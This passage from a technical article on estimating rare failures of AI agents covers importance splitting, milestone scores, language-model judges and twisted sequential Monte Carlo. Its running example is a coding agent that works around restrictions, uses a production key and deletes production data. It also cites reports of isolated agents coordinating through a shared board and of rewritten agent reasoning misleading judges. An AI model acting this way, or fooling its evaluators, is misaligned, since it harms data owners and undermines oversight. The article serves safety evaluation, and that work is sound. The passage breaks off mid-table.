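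The fraction of milestones completed is still a crude measure of danger. An agent that has written the harmful script but not had it reviewed has completed 2/4 of route B, the same fraction as an agent that has connected to production and completed 3/6 of route A. If each remaining step on route A has a probability of 0.1, the connected agent has h = 0.001. If the script has a 0.2 chance of passing review and then a 0.1 chance of deleting data, the agent that wrote it has h = 0.02, twenty times as much. To correct this, the evaluator can give each milestone a weight of −log₁₀ q, where q is its estimated probability given the milestones before it. The score of a prefix is then minus the total weight of the milestones remaining on its most likely route, which gives −3 for the connected agent and −1.7 for the one with the script. When only one route matters, this score is the base-10 logarithm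 of h.

When milestones form a single ordered ladder, weights don't affect an adaptive run, because they don't change which prefix ranks higher. Weights matter only when trajectories can pass different sets of milestones. The probabilities can come from trial runs or the evaluator's judgement, and even rough values may be enough to rank the two routes.

A test in the 2013 paper suggests how much precision an unweighted count can lose. Jegourel and colleagues simulated a system with four components of each of three types and estimated the probability that all twelve would be broken at once. They used the total number of broken components as the score, although the types broke at different rates and the repair crew repaired them in a set order of priority. The true probability was 1.177 × 10⁻⁷, and the estimates from 100 runs averaged 1.34 × 10⁻⁷. The standard deviation of a single run's estimate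 was 69 percent of the true value. The formula for equally dangerous prefixes predicts about 29 percent, given the paper's step probabilities and 1,000 simulations per level. A likely reason for the difference is that systems with the same number of broken components had very different chances of total failure, depending on which types were broken.

### Finer scores inside a long stage

An agent might connect to production early and spend a hundred steps there before it gains write access, if it ever does, with its score staying at 3 the whole time. Jegourel and colleagues suggest using a heuristic to separate trajectories between two logical levels. For the coding agent, the evaluator could raise the score to 3.2 when the agent lists the database's user roles, to 3.4 when it tries a command that needs write access and gets an error, and to 3.6 when it looks for another account. Keeping these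 scores below 4 ensures that no agent without write access can outrank one that has it.

The time left affects h too, so it can also separate prefixes within a stage. Jegourel, Legay and colleagues (2015) tested a heuristic of this sort in *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers*, using a dining philosophers model with 150 philosophers in which the event had a probability of about one in a million. Their finer score favored philosophers who reached each stage early.

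| Score and algorithm | Levels | Standard deviation of the estimate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stages, fixed levels | 5 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 s |
| Stages plus time heuristic, adaptive levels | 109 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.4 s |
| Five stages, average of five parallel runs | 5 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 s |

The finer score cut the error by more than half but took about three times as long. Averaging five runs with the coarse score gave an error almost as low, in less time, on a four-core processor. So an evaluator with plenty of hardware may not need to refine a coarse score that already puts the stages in the right order. However, the algorithm changed along with the score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the score's effect.

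### DeepMind's milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied milestones to language-model agents in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They wanted to estimate how often an agent would complete a task that it almost never completes, such as a step in a cyberattack. The arithmetic is the same as for a rare failure, with the dangerous success in place of the failure. The evaluator divides the task into subtasks, measures the success rate on each one given success on the one before, and multiplies the rates. To measure the later rates, the evaluator starts the agent as if it had already finished the earlier subtasks. The DeepMind team did this with a "golden" solution written by a person.

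*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared the method's estimates with the results of complete runs on ten tasks. In each task, every step depended on the one before, such as following clues through a series of folders or debugging a script and using its output in a calculation. GPT-3.5 attempted four of the tasks and GPT-4o the other six. Each task got 100 complete runs and 100 samples per milestone, and the agent had to submit its intermediate answers so that a program could check them.

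The researchers graded the complete runs in two ways. The strict grade required the right answer at every milestone, in the right order. The outcome grade depended only on the final answer. All rates below are percentages.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Strict grade | Outcome grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Debug a script | 2 | 36.4 | 30 | 40 |
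| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6 | 20 | 25 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6 | 72 | 76 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 31.7 | 38 | 48 |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 5 | 39.2 | 46 | 79 |
| Food sales data | 2 | 76.9 | 73 | 95 |
| Fibonacci numbers | 3 | 24.8 | 27 | 29 |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6 | 58 | 91 |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95.2 | 96 | 96 |

Under the strict grade, the success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5 percent confidence interval on one task. Under the outcome grade, it fell outside on seven, and the estimate was too low each time. Two of these seven misses are small enough to be chance. On the Collatz task, for example, the interval ended at 75.3 percent and the observed rate was 76 percent. The misses on the scavenger hunt and the freon task are clearly too large for chance to explain.

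Højmark and colleagues attribute the underestimation to the milestones. A fixed sequence covers only some of the ways to succeed, and the product estimates the probability of succeeding in one of those ways. In the scavenger hunt, 79 runs found the right answer, but only 46 of them passed every milestone in order. Even with more samples, the estimate would settle near 46 percent instead of 79. The researchers chose tasks that favoured the method, and they expect larger errors on realistic work such as debugging a big codebase, where an agent can fix the bugs in many orders. Some of the gap may also come from strict grading, which failed any run that submitted one wrong intermediate value but finished correctly, even if the run hadn't found a different solution.

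The milestone method discards any success that bypasses a milestone. Splitting can avoid this bias by applying the failure test to every trajectory, so that a failure on route B counts however low the trajectory's score was just before. Its estimates are then correct on average, though the estimate from a single run can still be as far off as the milestone method's.

DeepMind also had a fallback for agents that could not get past a milestone. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and an expert picks the first one that would make progress. The method then multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), where i is the chosen action's position in the list. This factor is at most one half, even when the agent would have taken the first action anyway. Højmark and colleagues found that the method underestimated the success rate on every task. On the repeated doubling task, it gave 0.4 percent,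 the product of eight factors of one half, while the agent's actual success rate was 96 percent.

### Supplied states and missing routes

The milestone method makes two assumptions, and either can fail without the other. It assumes that every success passes the milestones in order, and that an agent started from a supplied state behaves like one that reached that state by itself.

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), which uses milestones to train agents, calls the second assumption the milestone Markov property. In the paper's example, once an agent has picked up an object, its success depends on what it does next, not on how it found the object.

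That is plausible for picking things up but much less so for an agent with a production key. Suppose one in ten agents that get the key do so by working around a restriction, and these connect with probability 0.2. The others find it during ordinary work and connect with probability 0.001. The true probability of this step is then about 0.021. An evaluator who writes an ordinary-looking transcript as the starting state would measure 0.001, which is about 20 times too low. If the transcript instead showed the agent working around the restriction, the evaluator would measure 0.2, which is almost ten times too high. A supplied state can therefore make the estimate too high or too low, while a missing route can only make it too low.

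Højmark and colleagues started each stage from the agent's own successful runs, as splitting does, rather than from supplied states. Their results therefore test the assumption about milestones but provide little evidence about DeepMind's golden solutions. In the table, the difference between the milestone estimate and the strict grade comes from restarting and from chance, and is mostly small. The difference between the strict and outcome grades comes from successes that the milestones exclude. For the scavenger hunt, these differences are 7 and 33 percentage points, respectively.

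Under the strict grade, the only large relative error was on the program-modification task, where the estimate was 0.1 percent and the observed rate was 1 percent. With 100 samples at each of two stages, an estimate of 0.1 percent means the two success counts multiply to only about ten. The observed rate comes from a single success. Both numbers are too imprecise to show what went wrong, and this is the only task in the set where success was even close to rare.

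These results come from models that are now several generations old. Newer models may find more ways around a planned sequence, or may more reliably follow instructions to submit intermediate answers, and the old results don't show which effect is larger. Later papers that use milestones have not repeated the comparison. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, writing in October 2026, do not test the assumption about supplied states, and one of their conditions rules out alternative routes and skipped milestones from the start. They also don't count the resources needed to get the agent to each milestone state.

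*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses supplied states in a setting where they are safe. The task is a disk-moving puzzle with a prescribed strategy that fixes the correct move at every step. The researchers can therefore sample steps at random, give the model the exact input it would have received if every earlier step had been correct, and measure its error rate. A correct run has no alternative route and no hidden history, a structure that few agent failures share.

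### When hand-written milestones are useful

A ladder like the one for route A is easy to audit, because anyone can read its six rows, check them against the logs, and dispute a particular score. It is also fast to score, since a program can search a log for a login in a fraction of the time a language model takes to read a transcript. Five of the six milestones depend on what the files, tools and database record, so an agent can't lower its score by describing a dangerous action in reassuring terms. The exception is the draft command, which an agent could assemble from pieces that no simple text search would match.

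A capability evaluation can ask the agent to submit intermediate results, but a failure evaluation can't ask it to report that it has just found a key it shouldn't have. Milestones for failures have to come from records the test environment already keeps. A score based on these records gives no credit for a decision the agent reaches in its reasoning, though that decision may matter more than the next file it opens.

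A coarse score is a problem mainly at the bottom of the ladder. In the worked run, 888 of the 1,000 trajectories never reached level 1, and they all get the same score, including any in which the agent is writing a harmful migration script. Adding milestones near the top would not distinguish between them. Skipped milestones are easier to handle, because scoring by the highest milestone reached keeps the ranking sensible. However, a sudden jump still leaves the algorithm with few distinct prefixes to copy.

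The most serious weakness is that the list can only contain milestones its author imagined. Jegourel and colleagues started from a formal property and a complete model of the system, and Budde and colleagues started from a finished fault tree. An evaluator of a coding agent has neither, and usually works from past incidents and guesses about how an agent might misbehave. A score for single trajectories also cannot capture a failure that arises from coordination. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another shared a message board and reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

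## Severity scorers and language-model judges

A list of milestones leaves out whatever its author didn't foresee. An evaluator can instead have a model read each prefix and rate it, without deciding in advance which events matter. The rating might measure how bad the output already is (its severity) or how likely the prefix is to end in failure (its progress). Splitting requires a measure of progress, and severity is often a poor substitute.

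### Severity and progress

The table compares the two for four prefixes of the coding agent, with probabilities taken from the earlier examples.

| Prefix | Harm so far | Eventual-failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has deleted a scratch table in staging, as its task required | Slight and intended | About 0.000001 |
| It has connected to production, with three milestones to go | None | 0.001 |
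| It has written a harmful migration script that awaits review | None | 0.02 |
| The production data are gone | Severe | 1 |

A terminal scorer is a classifier or grader made for finished outputs, such as a toxicity classifier or a comparison of the database before and after a run. On a prefix, it measures the harm done so far, which is zero in the second and third rows, the same as for an agent that has done nothing. A grader that penalizes any deletion would rank the deletion of the scratch table above both. Early in a trajectory, a terminal scorer therefore mostly produces ties, which provide no basis for copying one prefix over another.

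It is hard to train a single score that both identifies failures and measures progress toward them. As Yang and colleagues point out, a threshold on the score would have to separate failures from non-failures across all relevant outputs, and the score would also need informative values on prefixes and on trajectories that never fail. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, notes a similar problem in robotics, where a reward can recognise final success correctly but still be too sparse or discontinuous to guide planning.

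Severity tracks progress toward failure when harm accumulates. For example, if a response counts as a failure once it reaches 20,000 tokens, it must pass 10,000 first. But a story can stay harmless until its last sentence, so its severity may not show how close it is to failure. Liu and colleagues still try a score for the rare event itself as one of their guides.

### RARETRAP: severity levels across prompts

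RARETRAP, a method from Eshra and colleagues (September 2026), estimates how often random prompts make a model run on or repeat itself. It draws 200 random numbers and uses the token embeddings of a surrogate model to convert them into a 40-token prompt, usually an unreadable mix of scripts. The model under test answers the prompt, and a formula measures the severity of the whole response, so the method never has to rate unfinished outputs.

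One severity measure is the response's length, with a failure threshold of 20,000 tokens. The other is repetition,

r = 1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄,

where D₂ is the share of the response's two-token sequences that are distinct, and D₃ and D₄ are the same for sequences of three and four tokens. A response with no repeats scores 0. The failure threshold is 0.99, which a response reaches if, for example, only 21 percent of its sequences are distinct at each length.

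For example, in a run on the model Qwen3-14B, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 responses had at least 330 tokens. RARETRAP kept the 100 prompts that produced them and varied those prompts to build a new sample of 1,000, all with responses at least that long. The longest tenth of the new sample had at least 562 tokens. In the third sample, 39.4 percent of responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a response that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394, or about 0.0039, based on 2,800 responses.

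The score only has to indicate which prompts are worth varying, because RARETRAP never continues a finished response. These levels are therefore not stages within a trajectory. The jump from 562 to 20,000 tokens also shows that there are few intermediate cases. Eshra and colleagues conclude that a response that fails to stop tends to run to whatever limit they set.

RARETRAP was tested on ten open-weight models, along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper's figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" applies only when the behaviour is common. RARETRAP first draws 200 responses, and if at least 20 of them count as failures, it reports that fraction and stops. It stopped there, without any splitting, in 16 of the 40 combinations of open-weight model, surrogate and behaviour. The other 24 took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, estimating the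 probability of reaching 20,000 tokens also took 3,700 evaluations, and the estimate was 0.00034.

The evidence that RARETRAP is accurate covers only fairly common events. In four configurations, the average of five runs fell within the 95 percent interval from direct sampling, but the smallest probability in the main results is about 0.0002, far above one in a million. Single estimates can also be imprecise. For Qwen3-14B, a separate run with the limit raised to 32,768 tokens gave 0.0076, almost double the 0.0039 estimated with a limit of 20,000. A higher limit can't make the event more likely under the same prompt distribution, so the difference must come from sampling error or from a change in the distribution. Ties can also stop the threshold from rising. In one test with 100 random numbers per prompt instead of 200, it stayed at 275 tokens for two rounds, and the paper reports no probability.

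For the coding agent, the matching severity measure would be the number of production records lost by the end of a trajectory. In almost every ordinary sample of 1,000 trajectories, this number is zero for all 1,000, so no threshold separates the top tenth from the rest and there is no first level.

### Designing a judge of partial progress

A language-model judge is a second model that reads a prefix and returns a rating. The first design choice is what to show it. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to decide which unfinished trajectories of a coding agent to branch during training. The judge gets the task, the recent actions and their results, and automatically extracted signals such as repeated actions. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether an unfinished coding trajectory will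 succeed. Its judge also gets the current changes to the code, and one of the paper's prompts condenses older steps into a running summary.

The input to a judge of failure risk should also include the parts of the agent's state that recent steps don't show, such as its current permissions and any pending jobs. The evaluator should take these from the environment's records.

The next choice is the rubric, the written criteria for the rating. In Yao and colleagues' method, the judge rates each criterion on a five-point scale, with a description of what the points mean, and cites evidence from the transcript. The score of a prefix x is the weighted average

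s(x) = Σₖ wₖ rₖ(x) / Σₖ wₖ,

where rₖ(x) is the rating on criterion k and wₖ is its weight.

Averaging the criteria works badly when a failure can happen by more than one route. Take three equally weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 1: unauthorised access, a destructive change waiting to be applied, and attempts to get around restrictions. A route B trajectory whose harmful script has passed review scores 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.33. A trajectory with weak signs of all three scores 0.4 on each and ranks higher. Taking the highest score instead puts the route B trajectory first, as the fault-tree rule for alternative causes would. The evaluator can also end the rubric with an open question about how likely the data are to be lost by any means, which lets the judge flag a route that no criterion describes.

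The judge may not have enough evidence to rate a criterion. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) lets a judge abstain in such cases. In a failure score, an abstention shouldn't count as a zero, because that would treat missing logs as a sign of safety.

The judge can rate each prefix separately or compare prefixes with each other. Comparison seems to help. When Yao and colleagues had their judge rate each continuation without seeing the others from the same starting point, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 3.0 percentage points for one agent and 4.0 for another. However, comparisons give only an order within a group, which is enough for weighted ensemble sampling but not for adaptive splitting. Comparing every pair among 1,000 prefixes would also take 499,500 judgments.

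Repeating the rating reduces random noise. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which describes training agents to operate phones, queries its judge several times and takes a majority vote. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) does the same for each sub-goal of a task. A vote suits yes-or-no questions, but an average is better for numerical scores because it keeps differences that a vote would discard. The average of five independent ratings has slightly less than half the standard deviation of a single rating, but averaging doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

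The evaluator should store each prefix's score and reuse it instead of running the judge again. Rescoring could give identical copies different scores, and a prefix that had crossed a level could later appear to be below it. In adaptive splitting, rescoring would also move the point from which a copy restarts.

False alarms still build up when scores are stored. If a trajectory keeps its highest score so far, one mistaken rating is enough to carry it over a level. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent checks, 64 percent of harmless trajectories would cross the level. Checking less often, or averaging several ratings at each check, would reduce this share.

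### When most selected prefixes are harmless

Even a fairly accurate judge selects mostly harmless prefixes when dangerous ones are rare. For example, a checkpoint might have 10,000 prefixes, of which 50 (0.5 percent) are dangerous, meaning they have a real chance of ending in failure. A judge that flags 90 percent of the dangerous prefixes and 5 percent of the harmless ones would select 45 dangerous prefixes and about 498 harmless ones, so only about 8 percent of the selected prefixes would be dangerous.

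The judge's flag is still useful. If a weighted ensemble gives half of its 10,000 places to the flagged group, about 414 of those places go to dangerous prefixes, and the unflagged group adds about three more. Without the judge, dangerous prefixes would fill only 50 places. The 414 copies descend from only 45 distinct prefixes, so they carry less information than 414 independent prefixes would.

The table varies the judge's two error rates, with 0.5 percent of prefixes dangerous throughout.

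| Harmless prefixes flagged | Dangerous prefixes caught | Selected prefixes that matter | Dangerous prefixes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 8% | 10% |
| 5% | 99% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 31% | 10% |
| 1% | 60% | 23% | 40% |

The judge in the last row looks almost three times as efficient as the one in the first, but it misses four times as many dangerous prefixes. Evaluators would therefore pick the wrong judge if they chose by how many of its alarms were real.

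Repeated ratings help greatly if the judge's errors are independent. With a majority vote of three, the judge in the first row would flag 0.7 percent of harmless prefixes and catch 97 percent of dangerous ones, so about 40 percent of the selected prefixes would be dangerous. But if the false alarms come from a type of harmless transcript that the judge always flags, that share stays at about 8 percent, the same as with a single vote.

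### Why a noisy judge can leave the estimate unbiased

In weighted ensemble sampling, the judge's errors do not change the expected weights. If the algorithm draws n children from a group with total weight W, a prefix of weight w in that group gets nw/W children on average. Each child has weight W/n, so the expected total weight of the prefix's children is w, whichever group the judge put it in. Randomness in the judge's ratings only makes the grouping random, so the unbiasedness proof by Liu and colleagues still applies.

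The proof requires that the judge use only what is known at the checkpoint, that its rating not influence what the agent does next, and that the evaluator correct the weights for every copy and removal. Li and colleagues' training method stops branches whose scores are far below the median and doesn't reweight the rest. That may be acceptable for training, but a probability estimate made this way would count every stopped trajectory as harmless, including any that would have failed. Splitting can drop a low-scoring prefix only at random, and it must transfer that prefix's weight to the survivors.

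The evaluator can also introduce bias between runs by rewriting the rubric until the estimate looks plausible and then reporting only the last run, which selects results by their value. The guarantee still holds if the evaluator uses trial runs to settle the rubric and then starts a fresh estimation run.

The proof would also hold for a judge whose ratings were pure noise, but such a judge would perform as badly as the random bins that Liu and colleagues used as a control.

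### Using the same judge as the failure test

If the judge also labels which finished trajectories are failures, the run estimates the probability that the judge labels a trajectory a failure. Suppose the true failure probability is one in a million, and the judge detects 90 percent of real failures but wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless trajectories. The run would estimate a failure probability of about one in 10,000, a hundred times the true rate. Adding samples would reduce the estimate's variance without correcting this error.

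If the same judge provides both the progress score and the failure test, failures it doesn't recognize are never counted, however many runs are sampled. A judge that misses one route to failure also gives low scores to prefixes on that route, which makes those failures hard to sample. A separate failure test would still count the few that are sampled.

A database comparison avoids both problems, but some failures have no mechanical test. For example, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a judge's harm scores to estimate how often models produce harmful answers. In such cases, the evaluator can use a different judge for the failure test and have people check a sample of its verdicts, including some on trajectories it judged harmless.

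### Process reward models as scores

A process reward model is trained to rate the intermediate steps of a solution. Li and colleagues use an existing one, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B, in one version of their method. They reformat the transcript as a problem and a response, score each step with the model, and combine the scores by taking the last, the mean, the maximum, or a mix of the last and the mean.

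The choice between the mean, last and maximum score matters more for rare failures than for ordinary tasks. If the agent finds a production key at step 12 of 60, the maximum still reflects it at step 60, but the mean barely changes and the last score does not include it.

But the quality of a step doesn't measure progress toward failure. Yao and colleagues distinguish a process reward model, which rates a local action, from their own judge, which predicts the eventual outcome. On route B, every step may be competent work on the assigned task, so a process reward model would have no basis for a low score. Reversing the score to look for bad steps would mainly find agents that do the task badly.

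Some systems called "process reward models" can't rate prefixes. The one in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores only completed trajectories, to separate careful from careless work among those with the same outcome. The reward in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* is the average of progress (the share of necessary sub-goals reached) and quality (the number of necessary sub-goals divided by the number of steps taken). For a task with four sub-goals, an agent that reaches all four in 40 steps gets 0.55, while one that reaches two in four steps gets 0.75. Rewarding efficiency makes sense in training, but a splitting score built this way would rank the agent that has reached half the sub-goals above the one that has reached them all.

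### How well judges rate unfinished trajectories

The most direct measurements come from Yao and colleagues, who used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check whether a fix works. An agent made eight attempts at each problem. A scorer chose one attempt after 20 steps, and they recorded whether it eventually solved the problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved for two agents.

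| How the attempt was chosen | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| By OpenHands Critic, from the first 20 steps | 57.8 | 64.2 |
| By the rubric judge, from the first 20 steps | 64.8 | 68.6 |
| With perfect knowledge of the outcomes | 76.2 | 78.6 |

OpenHands Critic, a model trained to predict outcomes from partial trajectories, did no better than chance here. Yao and colleagues suggest that such critics perform poorly with agents and tools unlike those they were trained on. The rubric judge gained about six points for one agent and four for the other, roughly a third of the possible improvement. The comparison isn't exact, because the judge chose among separately generated prefixes that the agent then completed, while the other rows use one shared set of finished attempts.

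In a second experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a rubric for each problem with access to past outcomes, and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna used it to rate 40-step prefixes. Across 21,938 pairs of prefixes with different outcomes, the judge gave the successful one the higher score 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even a perfect score wouldn't reach 100 percent, because each prefix has only one recorded ending, which depends partly on chance. For example, if two prefixes have success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and exactly one succeeds, it is the better one only 69 percent of the time.

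The difficulty is partly that early steps contain little information. Yao and colleagues tested a milestone-like score that used the answer key. It measured the share of files changed in the reference fix that the agent had already touched. At its best, around step 25, this score ranked a random successful trajectory above a random failed one only 61 percent of the time. Agents that failed had often looked at the right files too.

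Li and colleagues report gains of up to 5.0 percentage points on SWE-bench from training with scored branches. This is weaker evidence about the scores because, as the robotics survey cautions, an agent's improvement after training doesn't prove that the reward measured progress faithfully. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compares judges with expert labels for success, side effects and repetition, but only on finished trajectories.

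No published study appears to test a language-model judge inside splitting for agents that use tools. Li and colleagues copy promising prefixes but don't estimate a probability. Liu and colleagues estimate probabilities for generated text, but they guide the copying without a language-model judge. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* covers only single-turn queries and leaves multi-turn settings to future work. The measurements above concern success on tasks that agents solve more than half the time. A judge of rare failures would have to distinguish a prefix with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster from one with a one-in-a-million chance, and nobody seems to have measured how well judges do that.

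### Wording, length and the agent's own account

A judge's ratings can change with details that have no bearing on the risk, such as the wording of the rubric and the weights on its criteria. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) keeps the judge model fixed and revises only the rubric, using cases where the verdict was wrong, to reduce undeserved credit. Yao and colleagues raised the agreement between scores and outcomes from 66.4 to 72.9 percent on 3,410 held-out pairs by changing only the weights. That may overstate the gain on new trajectories, because the pairs used to fit the weights came from the same trajectories as the held-out pairs.

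A judge's scores can depend heavily on trajectory length. Yao and colleagues had a judge rate each of 500 trajectories every ten steps, without comparing it to others. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the final outcomes were the same. Over the same steps, the prediction error (measured as cross-entropy) rose from 0.755 to 3.514. Always answering 50 percent would give 0.693, so the ratings were worse than that even at step 10. This bias would mislead adaptive splitting, but weighted ensemble sampling removes most of it by comparing prefixes only at the same step.

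*BabelJudge* (2026) lists several faults of judges that read agent trajectories, including length bias and failing to notice a wrong value in a tool call. Missing a wrong value could be serious for the coding agent, because a routine deletion in staging and a disastrous one in production may differ only in the name of the database. A simple program that checks the name would catch the difference.

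Judges also rely too heavily on what agents write about themselves. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote agents' reasoning in 800 web trajectories, leaving the actions and observations unchanged, and raised judges' false positive rates by up to 90 percent. Those judges were assessing success. A judge of failure risk could produce false negatives instead, giving a low score to an agent because it claims to have checked the backups. The evaluator can have the judge score the actions and environment logs without the agent's reasoning, but this loses any warning the reasoning contains. Scoring each prefix both ways and keeping the higher rating preserves those warnings but produces more false alarms.

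## Learned value functions and twist functions

A language-model judge rates a prefix from general knowledge, without having seen how this agent's trajectories tend to end. An evaluator with finished trajectories can instead train a model on their outcomes and use its predictions as the progress score. Training this model is difficult because the failure it must learn to predict almost never occurs.

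### Training a classifier on outcomes

The evaluator runs the agent many times, applies the failure test to each finished trajectory and cuts the trajectories into prefixes. Each prefix gets the label 1 if its trajectory failed and 0 if it didn't. The evaluator then trains a classifier to predict the label from the prefix.

With enough data, its prediction approaches the eventual-failure probability h. If the classifier predicts q for a prefix, its average penalty under the usual training loss is

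−h log q − (1 − h) log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = h. The classifier therefore learns a probability although every label is a plain yes or no. The labels must come from the agent continuing normally, because changing its model or permissions changes h.

At one failure per million trajectories, collecting 100 failures for training takes as many trajectories as estimating the failure rate directly with a 10 percent error, so the evaluator would have the answer before training began. As Yang and colleagues point out, training such a model is itself a rare-event problem. Cutting a failed trajectory into 60 prefixes yields 60 positive labels but only one example of how the agent fails. A low average loss can also hide this shortage. A classifier that assigns every prefix a one-in-a-million chance of failure is useless as a score, yet its average loss is only about 0.000015.

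One common response is to balance the training set, with equal numbers of prefixes from failed and ordinary trajectories. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on estimating how often a random process ends up in a rare region, gives the log-odds of a perfectly trained classifier on such a set as log h plus a constant. In the coding-agent example, the odds are h divided by one in a million, so a prefix with h = 0.001 gets odds of 1,000 to 1 and one with h = 0.02 gets 20,000 to 1. The evaluator should use the log-odds as the score because the corresponding probabilities, 0.999 and 0.99995, are nearly the same. Balancing makes training easier but doesn't add any failed trajectories to learn from.

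### Getting more informative labels

The evaluator can also continue each prefix several times and use the average result as its label. *LatticeSMC* (2026) does this for models that generate dance and music in chunks. It trains a small network on 3,500 prefixes, with 500 more for validation, and labels each one using eight continuations. For rare failures, eight continuations are enough only for prefixes near the end. A prefix with h = 0.1 has a 57 percent chance of at least one failure in eight continuations, but at h = 0.001 the chance is 0.8 percent, so nearly all such prefixes would get a label of zero.

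The evaluator can train the model on the recursion for h, which spreads information from each failure to many earlier prefixes. The target for each prefix is the model's own average prediction one step later, and the final outcome is used directly only at the last step. This training still needs some failures, because a model that predicts zero everywhere satisfies the recursion except just before a failure.

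A splitting run provides much richer training data. The worked run in the first section produced 95 failures from 5,910 stretches of simulation. Each of its 112 prefixes at level 1 could have had 100,000 descendants at the end, so dividing a prefix's number of failed descendants by 100,000 gives an estimate of h for that prefix. These estimates average 8.5 × 10⁻⁶, close to the true 10⁻⁵. But all 95 failures followed route A, because the run's milestones were on that route. Training a score on these failures would make it rank prefixes on route A more finely but would give it no information about migration scripts.

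*Foresight* avoids waiting for failures by starting from states in which the rare event has already happened, simulating onward as the system returns to normal, and reversing the recorded paths. This method can't be used for agents, because an agent that carried on after deleting a database would not retrace the steps that led to the deletion.

Whatever labels are used, the evaluator should test the score on the kind of prefixes it will rank during splitting. *LatticeSMC* measures how predictable future reward is among prefixes from many conditions and, separately, among prefixes from a single condition. A classifier for coding agents might do well on a mixed test set just by learning that database tasks are riskier than website tasks. If the splitting run covers only one database task, every prefix shares that feature, and the classifier may have no other basis for ranking them.

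*Foresight* warns that averaging the classifier's predictions over ordinary starting points, instead of splitting, gives a biased estimate if the classifier is miscalibrated, and that this estimate has no error bar. A miscalibrated classifier causes no such bias if it only guides sampling and the failure test still determines the outcome.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) presents a general way to guide sampling with a learned function, called a twist function. Sequential Monte Carlo grows many partial sequences in parallel, and at intervals copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. The twist function supplies the part of each weight that depends on how the sequence is likely to continue.

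Let p₀(s) be the probability that the model generates the complete text s, and let φ(s) be a non-negative rating of that text. The target distribution is

σ(s) = p₀(s) φ(s) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(s) φ(s).

Z is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities in σ sum to one. If φ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, Z is the failure probability that the evaluator wants to estimate, and σ is the model's distribution conditional on failure.

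The rating φ applies only to finished text. To guide generation before then, Zhao and colleagues define an intermediate target at each step t,

πₜ(s₁:ₜ) ∝ p₀(s₁:ₜ) ψₜ(s₁:ₜ),

where s₁:ₜ is the text up to step t and ψₜ is the twist function. At the last step, φ takes the place of ψ. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. It extends each of K prefixes by a token drawn from a proposal q, which may be the model itself.
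2. It gives each extended prefix the incremental weight wₜ = [p₀(sₜ | s₁:ₜ₋₁) / q(sₜ | s₁:ₜ₋₁)] × [ψₜ(s₁:ₜ) / ψₜ₋₁(s₁:ₜ₋₁)], with ψ₀ = 1.
3. It draws K prefixes from the current ones, with replacement, in proportion to their weights.
4. After the last step, it multiplies together the average weights of all the steps. The product is the estimate of Z.

The estimate is unbiased for any positive twist. When the model is the proposal, the weights along one line of descent are ψ₁, ψ₂/ψ₁, ψ₃/ψ₂ and so on, ending with φ divided by the previous step's twist. Their product is φ, because each weight cancels the twist from the step before. If the twist is too high for a prefix, that prefix gets too many copies, but the later weights of those copies are correspondingly low.

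Zhao and colleagues prove that the optimal twist is proportional to the expected value of φ over the model's possible continuations of the prefix. For a yes-or-no failure, this expected value is h, the probability of eventual failure, so the optimal twist is proportional to h and satisfies the same recursion. The constant factor has no effect because it enters at one step and cancels at the next.

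*Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) requires the twist to be positive wherever the optimal twist is positive. If a learned twist were zero for every prefix with a migration script, resampling would remove route B, and the estimate would be too low on average, no matter how many runs were averaged. A small positive minimum for the twist prevents this bias, although the estimate can still vary enormously.

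### A two-step example

Suppose the coding agent takes two actions, and failure is much more common than one in a million to keep the numbers readable. With probability 0.1, the agent first searches for a production key, and then deletes the data with probability 0.1. Otherwise it first does ordinary work, and then deletes the data with probability 0.001. The total failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0109.

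The table shows the expected results for 1,000 trajectories. In every column, the agent chooses its own actions, and the twist only determines the copying after the first action. The second twist is exactly h. The third is ten times too low for agents that searched for a key.

| | No twist | Exact twist | Third twist |
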